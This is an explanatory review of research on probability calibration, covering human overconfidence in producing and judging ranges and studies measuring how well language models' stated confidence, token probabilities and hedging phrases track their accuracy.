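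In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) took the results for the first three forms from earlier work by Juslin and Persson and tested the fourth themselves. Psychologists use the term "format dependence" for the way overconfidence changes with the form of the question.

The usual measure of overconfidence works directly for choices between two answers but needs small adjustments for the other question forms. Rating a statement 20% likely to be true counts as 80% confidence that it is false. When people produce ranges, overconfidence is the certainty the question asked for minus the share of ranges that contain the truth. When people instead judge how likely given ranges are to contain the truth, their average judged probability replaces the requested certainty.

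The ranges people give are far too narrow. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, report that ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the correct answer do so less than half the time. Even among ranges people are supposedly 100% certain of, often only about 40% contain the correct answer. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also found pronounced overconfidence in ranges but little in choices between two answers.

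### Producing and judging the same ranges

Before 2003, researchers had compared ranges, which have two ends, with one-sided questions such as whether Burma has more than 75 million people. Hansson and colleagues made the comparison fairer by having people judge ranges that others had produced. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges for countries' populations, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. Another twenty each judged one producer's ranges on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, then produced their own ranges for the same countries.

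The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and the published test statistics imply that the producers were about 16 points worse. On average, then, the producers were asked to be 75% sure of their ranges, the judges were about 59% sure of those ranges, and about 49% of the ranges contained the truth. When the judges produced ranges themselves, they became about as overconfident as the producers, so the gap did not arise because one group was more careful.

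In two experiments published in 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people were shown a range and judged how likely it was to contain the answer. They also used these judgments to get better ranges. A computer shows a range, the person judges its probability, and the computer widens or narrows the range until the judged probability reaches the desired level.

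Other methods still have people build the range, but in smaller steps. Soll and Klayman reported in 2004 that asking separately for a low and a high estimate reduces overconfidence modestly. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all possible answers into intervals and asked for the probability of each. Someone might answer a question about the length of the Nile like this:

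| Length of the Nile | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 4,000 km | 5% |
| 4,000 to 5,000 km | 15% |
| 5,000 to 6,000 km | 30% |
| 6,000 to 7,000 km | 30% |
| 7,000 to 8,000 km | 15% |
| Over 8,000 km | 5% |

The researcher can read a 90% range of 4,000 to 8,000 km from the table. If the same person had answered "5,000 to 7,000 km" when asked directly for a 90% range, the table would show that they consider that range only 60% likely.

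This method significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments, and Haran reports in his dissertation that it sometimes eliminated overconfidence. The proposed explanation is that the method makes people consider every possible outcome. Alternatively, people may put some probability on an interval just because it is on the form, which would widen their ranges without making their judgments better informed. The benefit did not depend on the width of the whole range or of the intervals, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

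### How noise alone looks like overconfidence

One explanation of format dependence is that people know how sure they are but report it with random error. The examples below apply this to each form of question. The first two people have no idea of the answer, so they are right half of the time. When they try to report 50%, the number in their head is 10 points too high or too low, equally often. The third person, whose uncertainty is normally distributed, knows how wide a 90% range should be but makes half of the ranges 50% too wide and half 50% too narrow. The fourth judges how likely ranges are to contain the truth. The ranges contain it 60% of the time, and the person's judgments are 10 points too high or too low, equally often.

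| Form | Recorded answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and rate | 50% or 60%, since the scale starts at 50% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Rate a statement | 40% or 60%, both counted as 60% confidence | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Produce a 90% range | Too wide or too narrow | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Judge a range | 50% or 70% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

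When people with unbiased beliefs judge ranges, their errors cancel out. Their errors don't cancel out when they produce ranges, because widening a correct 90% range by half raises its chance of containing the truth only from 90% to 99%, whereas narrowing it by half lowers that chance to 59%.

*Overconfidence* therefore separates systematic overconfidence from effects that are statistically inevitable when judgements are imperfect, and still finds some systematic overconfidence. Noise in the width of ranges is too weak an explanation on its own. If the noise were symmetrical, as in the example, the share of ranges containing the truth would fall to 50% only if half of all ranges had no width. Soll and Klayman also found that overconfidence comes partly from variable widths, but mainly from ranges being too narrow on average.

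### How small samples make ranges too narrow

Hansson and colleagues explain the narrow ranges with a model they call naive sampling. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population remembers a few other Asian countries and treats them as if they represented all of Asia. If the person remembers four countries and one of them has between 25 and 60 million people, they judge it 25% likely that Burma's population is in that range. They produce a range of their own from the spread of the remembered populations.

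A small sample gives a roughly unbiased estimate of a proportion but usually understates the spread. Suppose someone remembers three countries and gives the smallest and largest populations as a 100% range. If Burma is like a fourth random draw, it has a one in four chance of being the smallest of the four and a one in four chance of being the largest. The range therefore contains Burma's population only half of the time. With n remembered countries, the share is

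$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is 60% for four remembered countries and 75% for seven. A person would have to remember 19 to reach 90%. The observed 40% for ranges that should be certain is what we would expect if people remembered two or three.

Ranges also contain too few true values when the requested certainty is lower. With four remembered cases, a 50% range contains only 39% of true values, even if the sample is centred correctly. In simulations, where the sample can also be off-centre, it contains 34%.

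Someone who judges a range remembers a new set of countries. If a 100% range built from three countries covers half of Asia's countries, then on average half of the countries the judge remembers will fall inside it, so the judge will say about 50%. If the judge remembered exactly the same countries as the person who produced the range, all of them would fall inside, and the format dependence would disappear. Hansson and colleagues suggest that their judges were still 10 points overconfident because the judges' memories partly overlapped with the producers'.

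The model also fits the finding that experts are often better calibrated, since they have more cases to remember. It is harder to apply when people have no obvious set of similar cases, as with the year of an invention. It also leaves out motives, such as wanting to avoid a range so wide that it sounds useless. Noise and small samples could both contribute to overconfidence, and the experiment on country populations doesn't measure how much each does.

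### Ranges that language models produce

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, so the answer to the penny question is 13, meaning about 10¹³ pennies. Small commercial models gave ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% certainty for 500 test questions. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

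Asking for more certainty hardly helped. Epstein and colleagues explain this with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer but works from only a slice of it each time, and treats this slice as the whole. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies from one query to the next. A range with requested certainty c should then contain the truth with probability

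$$c \times \beta$$

With β set to 0.65, this gives the following predictions for GPT-4o-mini.

| Requested certainty | Observed share containing the truth | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

With 500 questions, each observed share has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the predictions fit the data. But any explanation in which the share levels off near 65% would fit about as well. Asking for 50% ranges would be a better test, because the theory predicts that only about a third of them would contain the true answer.

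The theory also suggests a remedy if the slice moves from one answer to the next. A researcher can ask the same question many times and take a very low value among the lower ends and a very high value among the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the full range if their assumptions hold. If a model gives nearly the same range every time, repeating the question will help little.

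GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. When the researchers built ranges from the probabilities of different whole-number answers, the 90% ranges contained the true value 85% of the time, and the 99% ranges contained it 90% of the time. This suggests that the model's overconfidence comes partly from how it writes ranges, rather than from what it can estimate.

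Newer and larger models do better on some questions, but they still give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on forecasting 1,000 quantities, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025, using a news search. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90% ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. Three models also gave 80% and 95% ranges, and they widened their ranges when asked for more certainty, but not by enough.

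Leaving "90%" out of the request lowered GPT-5.4's share from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. These drops show that the ranges depend on the wording of the request, but they are not in themselves evidence of greater overconfidence, since a range given without a stated certainty doesn't imply 90% confidence.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse results with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models estimated population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and gave a 95% range for each. Depending on the model and its reasoning effort, only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true value. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not consistently improve calibration.

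Harder questions are probably only part of the reason these two studies differ. Hobor and colleagues' example prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, this phrase normally means the error from sampling a limited number of people, which is tiny in a large survey. A model that used this meaning would give a narrow range even if it was very uncertain about its own estimate. Researchers could test this by asking for a range that the model is 95% certain contains the true percentage.

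### Correcting ranges with known answers

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a developer can measure by how much on questions with known answers and widen new ranges to match. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this with a statistical guarantee. For each known answer y and range from L to U, Epstein and colleagues compute

$$s = \max\{L-y,\; y-U\}$$

A positive s is the distance by which the range missed, and a negative one means that the answer was inside. The researchers sort the scores from n questions and pick the score in position

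$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where 1 − α is the desired certainty. They then subtract this score, q, from the lower end of every new range and add it to the upper end.

For 90% certainty and 99 questions with known answers, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 2, a new range from 10³ to 10⁵ widens to 10¹ to 10⁷. If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, at least 90% of the widened ranges should contain the truth, however poor the original ranges were.

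On FermiEval, the correction widened the ranges and brought all the models close to the requested certainty. At 99%, it also improved results by 54% to 62% on a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, so the reduction in misses outweighed the penalty for extra width.

But the correction adds the same amount to every range, whether the model knows the subject well or is guessing. Hobor and colleagues instead multiplied the width of every range by the same factor, so wider ranges grew more. The new ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. This method works well only if the model gives wider ranges for its less accurate estimates.

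It is less clear whether such corrections would work on people. In the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says that no mathematical fix will work consistently for people, though changing how they think about the question might help a lot. He also says he doesn't know the research well. His view is compatible with the conformal guarantee, which covers only questions like those used for the correction. For both people and models, a factor measured on questions about country populations may be wrong for questions about interest rates.

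### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same effect in language models (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Across six question sets, 11 models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On logic problems from a law school entrance test, GPT-4o was 86% confident on average but got only 36% right. On reading questions from a college entrance test, GPT-o3 was 76% confident and got 98% right. The average gap of nine points therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

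Logic problems and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty of a single task. Each question describes a person by sex and the age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

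US life tables make it possible to calculate the true probability instead of waiting for anyone to die. Let a be the age already reached, k the guess, r the permitted error in years, and qᵢ the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Then

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, so each term is the chance of dying at exactly age i. The sum covers all ages close enough to the guess.

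When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose too little as the task got easier, by 46 percentage points compared with 82 for the true probability.

The table shows the results for each model. The difficulty column shows how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A value of 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty, and 0 means it adjusts fully. The last column shows the share of answers in which another model, checking the written reasoning, found strong evidence of figures memorised from the life tables.

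| Model | Average confidence | True probability | Calibration error (ECE) | Effect of difficulty | Memorised tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 55% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| GPT-o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
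| *Chat models* | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 53% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 54% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 48% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9% |

Nearly all the models guessed about equally well, and the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. The reasoning models did better than the chat models mainly at estimating how likely their guesses were to be right. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48.

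Memorised tables probably explain part of this advantage. Three of the five reasoning models showed strong evidence of them in at least half of their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chat model that adjusted best to difficulty, did so in a third of its answers. The two Claude reasoning models showed almost none, so their results are more informative. On answers with no sign of memorised figures, Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and Sonnet 4 had 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Haiku. The reasoning models still did better, but Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-4o was small, and the sets of questions were not identical. A model may also use memorised figures without mentioning them.

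### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

On an ordinary test, luck can produce this pattern. If researchers call a question hard because a model got it wrong, some of the hard questions will be ones the model usually gets right. The model's confidence reflects its usual performance, so it looks too high on those questions. Luck can't explain the LifeEval result, because the difficulty and the true probability both come from life tables, not from the model's mistakes.

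Random reporting errors aren't enough to explain the gap either. If a model's reports varied evenly around the true probability, the errors would mostly cancel out over many questions. Near 10%, errors can be larger upwards than downwards, but this asymmetry would have to raise the average by 25 points.

The models are better described as mixing the right answer with a habitual level of confidence. The averages for 1 and 20 years match reports that give 56% of the weight to the true probability and 44% to a fixed value of about 66%. LifeEval states the permitted error in the question, so the models had information about how hard it was but underused it. Mixing in a fixed value would be sensible if they lacked that information. "Regression to the mean" describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why the models underused what they were given.

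Models may underreact more than people do. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used procedures from experiments on people and found that people and models had similar biases on answers they were certain of, but that the models' bias rose sharply compared with people's as certainty fell.

### Testing format dependence in models

Models are severely overconfident in FermiEval, where they produce ranges, while some are well calibrated in LifeEval, where they judge ranges of a fixed width. These tasks resemble the two halves of the human experiment, but the studies used different questions and mostly different models, so comparing them does not test whether overconfidence depends on format. LifeEval also isn't pure judging, because the model chooses the centre of the range.

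A few studies have compared forms on the same questions, but none compares producing a range with judging one. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and o4-mini estimate statistics such as the average weight of adults with diabetes. The models either chose a probability distribution and its parameters or gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. Which form they used had no consequential effect on performance. In both forms the model has to produce the spread, so naive sampling would not predict a large difference between them.

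*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared ways of asking for a single probability. In one experiment, models gave several estimates, either with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems with a known correct probability by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average estimates that a model had already given changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request for weights therefore changed the estimates themselves, which is a different kind of format dependence from the one found with ranges. The result also suggests that methods that help people, such as spreading probability over several possibilities, may not help models.

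A direct test would follow the design of Hansson and colleagues. A model would produce ranges at several levels of certainty. In new conversations, the same model would then judge how likely each range is to contain the answer. Let c be the requested certainty, j the average judged probability and h the share of ranges that contain the truth. The effect of the form is the difference between the two overconfidence scores:

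$$(c-h)-(j-h)=c-j$$

Because the ranges are the same in both forms of the question, the true answers don't affect the difference in overconfidence between them. Researchers could therefore measure format dependence even on forecasts that nobody can check yet. They would need the answers only to find out which form is better calibrated.

The judging prompt shouldn't reveal the certainty originally requested, or the model could repeat it. Researchers also need to control who appears to have written the range. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares confidence in answers presented as the model's own with confidence in those presented as the user's. If a range appeared under the model's name in one condition and the user's in another, the attribution could explain a difference between them. Including ranges from other models would show whether their actual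 source matters. To cover all four forms, the study could also ask about cut-offs on the same quantities, once as a statement to rate and once as a choice between "above" and "below".

The results could help decide between the explanations. Suppose that 65% of the ranges a model is nearly certain about contain the truth, as in FermiEval. If the model samples naively and draws fresh samples to judge these ranges, it should give them about a 65% chance of containing the truth. If it instead uses a randomly placed slice containing 65% of its distribution to produce a range, and another such slice to judge it, the two slices will overlap by 82% on average, so it should give the ranges about an 82% chance. A judged probability close to 100% would mean that the model is just as overconfident when judging ranges as when producing them.

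## Whether numbers, words and token probabilities report the same uncertainty

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, and this estimate may be very different from the confidence the model states. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Large wrongly named Nicole Scherzinger as the winner of season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. Asked in seven different wordings how confident it was, the model gave an average of 96%, while the token probability of the same answer averaged 7%. A developer would show this answer to users if they relied on the stated confidence, but withhold it if they relied on the token probability.

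### Four measures for one answer

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Four measures of its confidence might give these results:

| Measure | How researchers get it | Result | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Ask for a percentage | 95% | The model may give much the same number to right and wrong answers |
| Hedging phrase | Ask for an answer in words and look up how people rate the phrase | "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra", about 75% | Readers disagree about what the phrase means |
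| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's text units | 71% | It depends on the exact wording, and some providers hide it |
| Agreement | Ask ten times and count the commonest answer | 8 of 10, or 80% | The model may make the same mistake every time |

The digits of a stated number also come from token probabilities. But those are the probabilities of writing "95", not of writing "Canberra", so nothing forces the two measures to match. (Models also tend to state the same few round numbers.)

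For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$c_{\text{token}} = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long, but it doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. A model that always gives the right city may divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Multiple-choice questions avoid this, because researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one.

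Measuring agreement among samples requires running the model repeatedly, and the result is imprecise. With ten samples, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 points. If the model answers with a single letter without reasoning first and the temperature is 1, agreement is only a rough estimate of the token probability. Agreement can add information when the model reasons before answering, or when it writes free text and researchers count different wordings as one answer.

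### Early studies and later comparisons

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a proposed answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. Kim and Kang (2026) recount in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that later studies comparing the methods disagreed. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, while Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence.

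More recent comparisons are less favourable to stated numbers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested all four measures on 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedging phrases and stated numbers. Some models stated a confidence below 25% in their chosen answer, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

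This ranking doesn't hold for every kind of question. When some of the models answered in free text, token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedging phrases. Training models to follow instructions made token probability and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of stated numbers and phrases. Tian and colleagues studied models trained with human feedback, which may help explain why stated confidence did well in their comparison.

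*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on general-knowledge questions in English, but that stated confidence was worse in African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than their token probability on the same questions. Gemma 3 4B answered only 16% of questions correctly, and both measures were too poorly calibrated to use, with an ECE of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability.

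Some evidence suggests that the measures draw on different information inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a study in which models computed their stated confidence while writing the answer and used information that the token probabilities did not contain. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence pointed in unrelated directions.

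### How the prompt changes token probability

An answer's token probability depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang measured how much this affects comparisons between token probability and stated confidence. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters give short answers to questions from four datasets and state the probability that each answer was correct. They then recorded each answer's token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed.

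| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to answer as briefly as possible | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. It separated right answers from wrong ones much better than token probability after the bare question, slightly worse after the instruction to be brief, and clearly worse after the original prompt.

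Most of this change came from the instruction to be brief. Also asking for a probability had almost no effect on AUROC. Brevity probably matters because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a model is unlikely to begin with "Canberra" even if its full answer would name Canberra every time.

There are 20 comparisons, one for each model on each dataset. Moving from the bare question to the original prompt changed the difference in ECE between the two measures by 0.287 on average. The difference after the bare question averaged 0.304 in size, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of measure. For AUROC, the change averaged 0.189, and the difference after the bare question averaged 0.145. The measure that performed better changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 comparisons for ECE and in 8 for AUROC, counting only cases that chance is unlikely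 to explain. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed changes at least as large.

This effect barely shows in average ECE. For token probability, average ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, because the models went from looking underconfident to looking overconfident. If 44% of answers are right, average confidences of 15% and 73% are both 29 points off. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are. Token probability was usually better calibrated after the original prompt when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was below 50%.

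The rule for marking answers also affects the difference in ECE. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with an accepted answer, the difference changed by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

This doesn't show that Tian and colleagues were wrong, since they studied other models and estimated the probabilities by sampling. But a claim that stated confidence is better calibrated means little without the full prompt used to get the token probabilities, the rule for marking answers and the accuracy. In Kim and Kang's data, average ECE was lower (better) for token probability than for stated confidence, at about 0.31 compared with 0.43, after every prompt used for the main comparison. Stated confidence did better only on AUROC, and only when the prompt did not ask for a short answer.

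Comparisons on multiple-choice questions are probably more reliable. When the models saw the options and had to reply with a letter, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 and never changed which measure did better. The prompt can still affect calibration. Terranova and colleagues found that the ECE of token probability was 0.11 when the model only chose a letter and 0.28 when it also had to write a hedging phrase.

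A developer who uses token probability to decide which answers to show should measure it after the prompt the product uses and set the threshold from those measurements. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a 50% threshold would have rejected an average answer after the bare question and accepted it after the original prompt. Answers produced under different instructions need their own threshold. When both were scored after the original prompt, the answer a model had produced under that prompt scored 19 points higher than the answer it had given to the same question under different instructions.

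### Reworded prompts and changed answers

A useful measure of confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and move when the answer changes. Xia and colleagues tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 4,000 factual questions. They did not test agreement among samples. The table's figures are all in percentage points, and the first two columns of figures are standard deviations.

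| Measure | Spread across reworded prompts | Spread across wordings of the same answer | Response to a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 9.6 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Token probability | 8.4 | 2.7 | 19.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 6.1 | 1.5 | 22.9 |
| Random numbers | 27.2 | 24.6 | 9.1 |

The last column shows how much larger the gap in confidence is between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Random numbers don't score zero because the measure ignores the direction of the difference, so noise counts as a response. Stated confidence scored lower than random numbers. It was very stable when an answer was reworded, but mainly because it hardly changed for any answer. Models differed widely, from 1.3 points for OLMo 2 13B to 15.0 for Llama 3.3 70B.

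The first column can't be compared directly with the others. For stated confidence, Xia and colleagues changed the confidence question itself, including its scale and whether it asked for a number or a phrase. For the other measures, they changed only the instruction to answer. When they changed only that instruction for stated confidence too, its spread fell to 3.2 points. How a team asks for confidence therefore matters much more than how it asks for the answer. For one answer, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the confidence question.

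Token probability looks much steadier in Xia and colleagues' results than in Kim and Kang's experiment, where it rose from 15% to 73%. The results are compatible because all ten of Xia and colleagues' instructions asked for a short answer, so they didn't include the change that had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's.

Kim and Kang also tested how stated confidence changes with the answer. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. A correct answer got 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got the higher probability in 32% of pairs and the same probability in 46%. If ties count as half, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models gave obviously unsuitable answers, taken from different questions,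 an average of only 18%, so they could lower their confidence.

Stated confidence depended more on how a correct answer was spelled than on whether a plausible answer was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, models gave the dataset's standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. The models themselves used the standard form much more often, so stated confidence may partly measure how familiar an answer looks. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's, without being told which model had written either.

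### How people read hedging words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities in its reports. "Likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10% (Verma, Howgego and Padma). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. People read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

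The gap can be large. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public put "very likely" at 62% on average. A typical reader may put it higher, since a minority of low answers can pull an average down.

Printing the numbers next to the words raised the share of people who interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does only from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Someone who reads "very likely (greater than 90%)" and still answers 70% may be giving their own opinion about the climate. FERN cites one of the researchers as saying that people's opinions affect how they interpret the phrases. Budescu also blames the definitions, because the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than the ones people use in daily life.

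A phrase can also mean different things in different sentences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found in eight experiments with 4,150 participants (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*) that "unlikely" suggested less agreement among scientists than positive wording for the same low probability, such as "a small probability". Converting a hedge to a single number loses these differences in meaning.

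People also interpret chatbot-style hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues asked 7 to 10 native speakers per language for the lowest and highest probability that each sentence seemed to express. For English sentences, the ranges averaged 23 points wide. For 11% of all sentences, the ranges fell into separate groups that did not overlap. For example, some Japanese speakers thought a doubly hedged sentence meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be A" expressed almost no confidence, while others thought it expressed moderate uncertainty. Japanese speakers also gave confident sentences lower ratings than speakers of other languages did. A model wrote separate sentences for each language, so this difference may come from the sentences as well as the readers.

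### Hedges and numbers from the same model

Researchers have to convert a model's hedges into numbers before they can compare them with the numbers it reports. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences that models had written at different levels of confidence. They kept only the ratings close to the average for the intended level, about a quarter of the total, and then dropped sentences with fewer than three ratings left. This left a benchmark of 1,622 sentences, each with an average rating. The filtering removes careless answers but also much of the real disagreement. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70%.

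They trained a small model to predict the ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. They then used it to score the hedges of ten models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and of three of these models on two easier sets. With no special instruction, the hedges on SimpleQA were mostly little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table shows SimpleQA results for four models prompted to hedge if they were uncertain.

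| Model | ECE, hedges | ECE, numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Across all models and question sets, hedges had the lower calibration error in 13 of 16 comparisons, but numbers had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16. We would expect this if asking for hedges mainly lowers a model's average confidence, which reduces overconfidence without improving the ranking of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, because its hedges were much better than its numbers on both measures. Refusals complicate the comparison, since they were counted as zero confidence for AUROC but excluded from calibration error.

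The scoring method can also penalize hedges. Terranova and colleagues used a version of ECE that spreads each phrase over the range of probabilities that people associate with it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always uses a phrase that people place around 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its ECE would be about 0.12, whereas it would be zero if the model stated 70%. The hedges in their study did better than the stated numbers despite this penalty.

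Models interpret hedging words much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models convert 11 expressions to numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order. They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also about 5 points higher on average (the two sum to 96% for models and 85% for people). A patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore expect them slightly less often than the model's own number for the word implies.

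Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. The answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 nano's average error was 27 points, which is worse than the 25 points that would result from always answering 50. For the better models, the error was smaller than the range of numbers that a single reader accepts as the meaning of a typical phrase.

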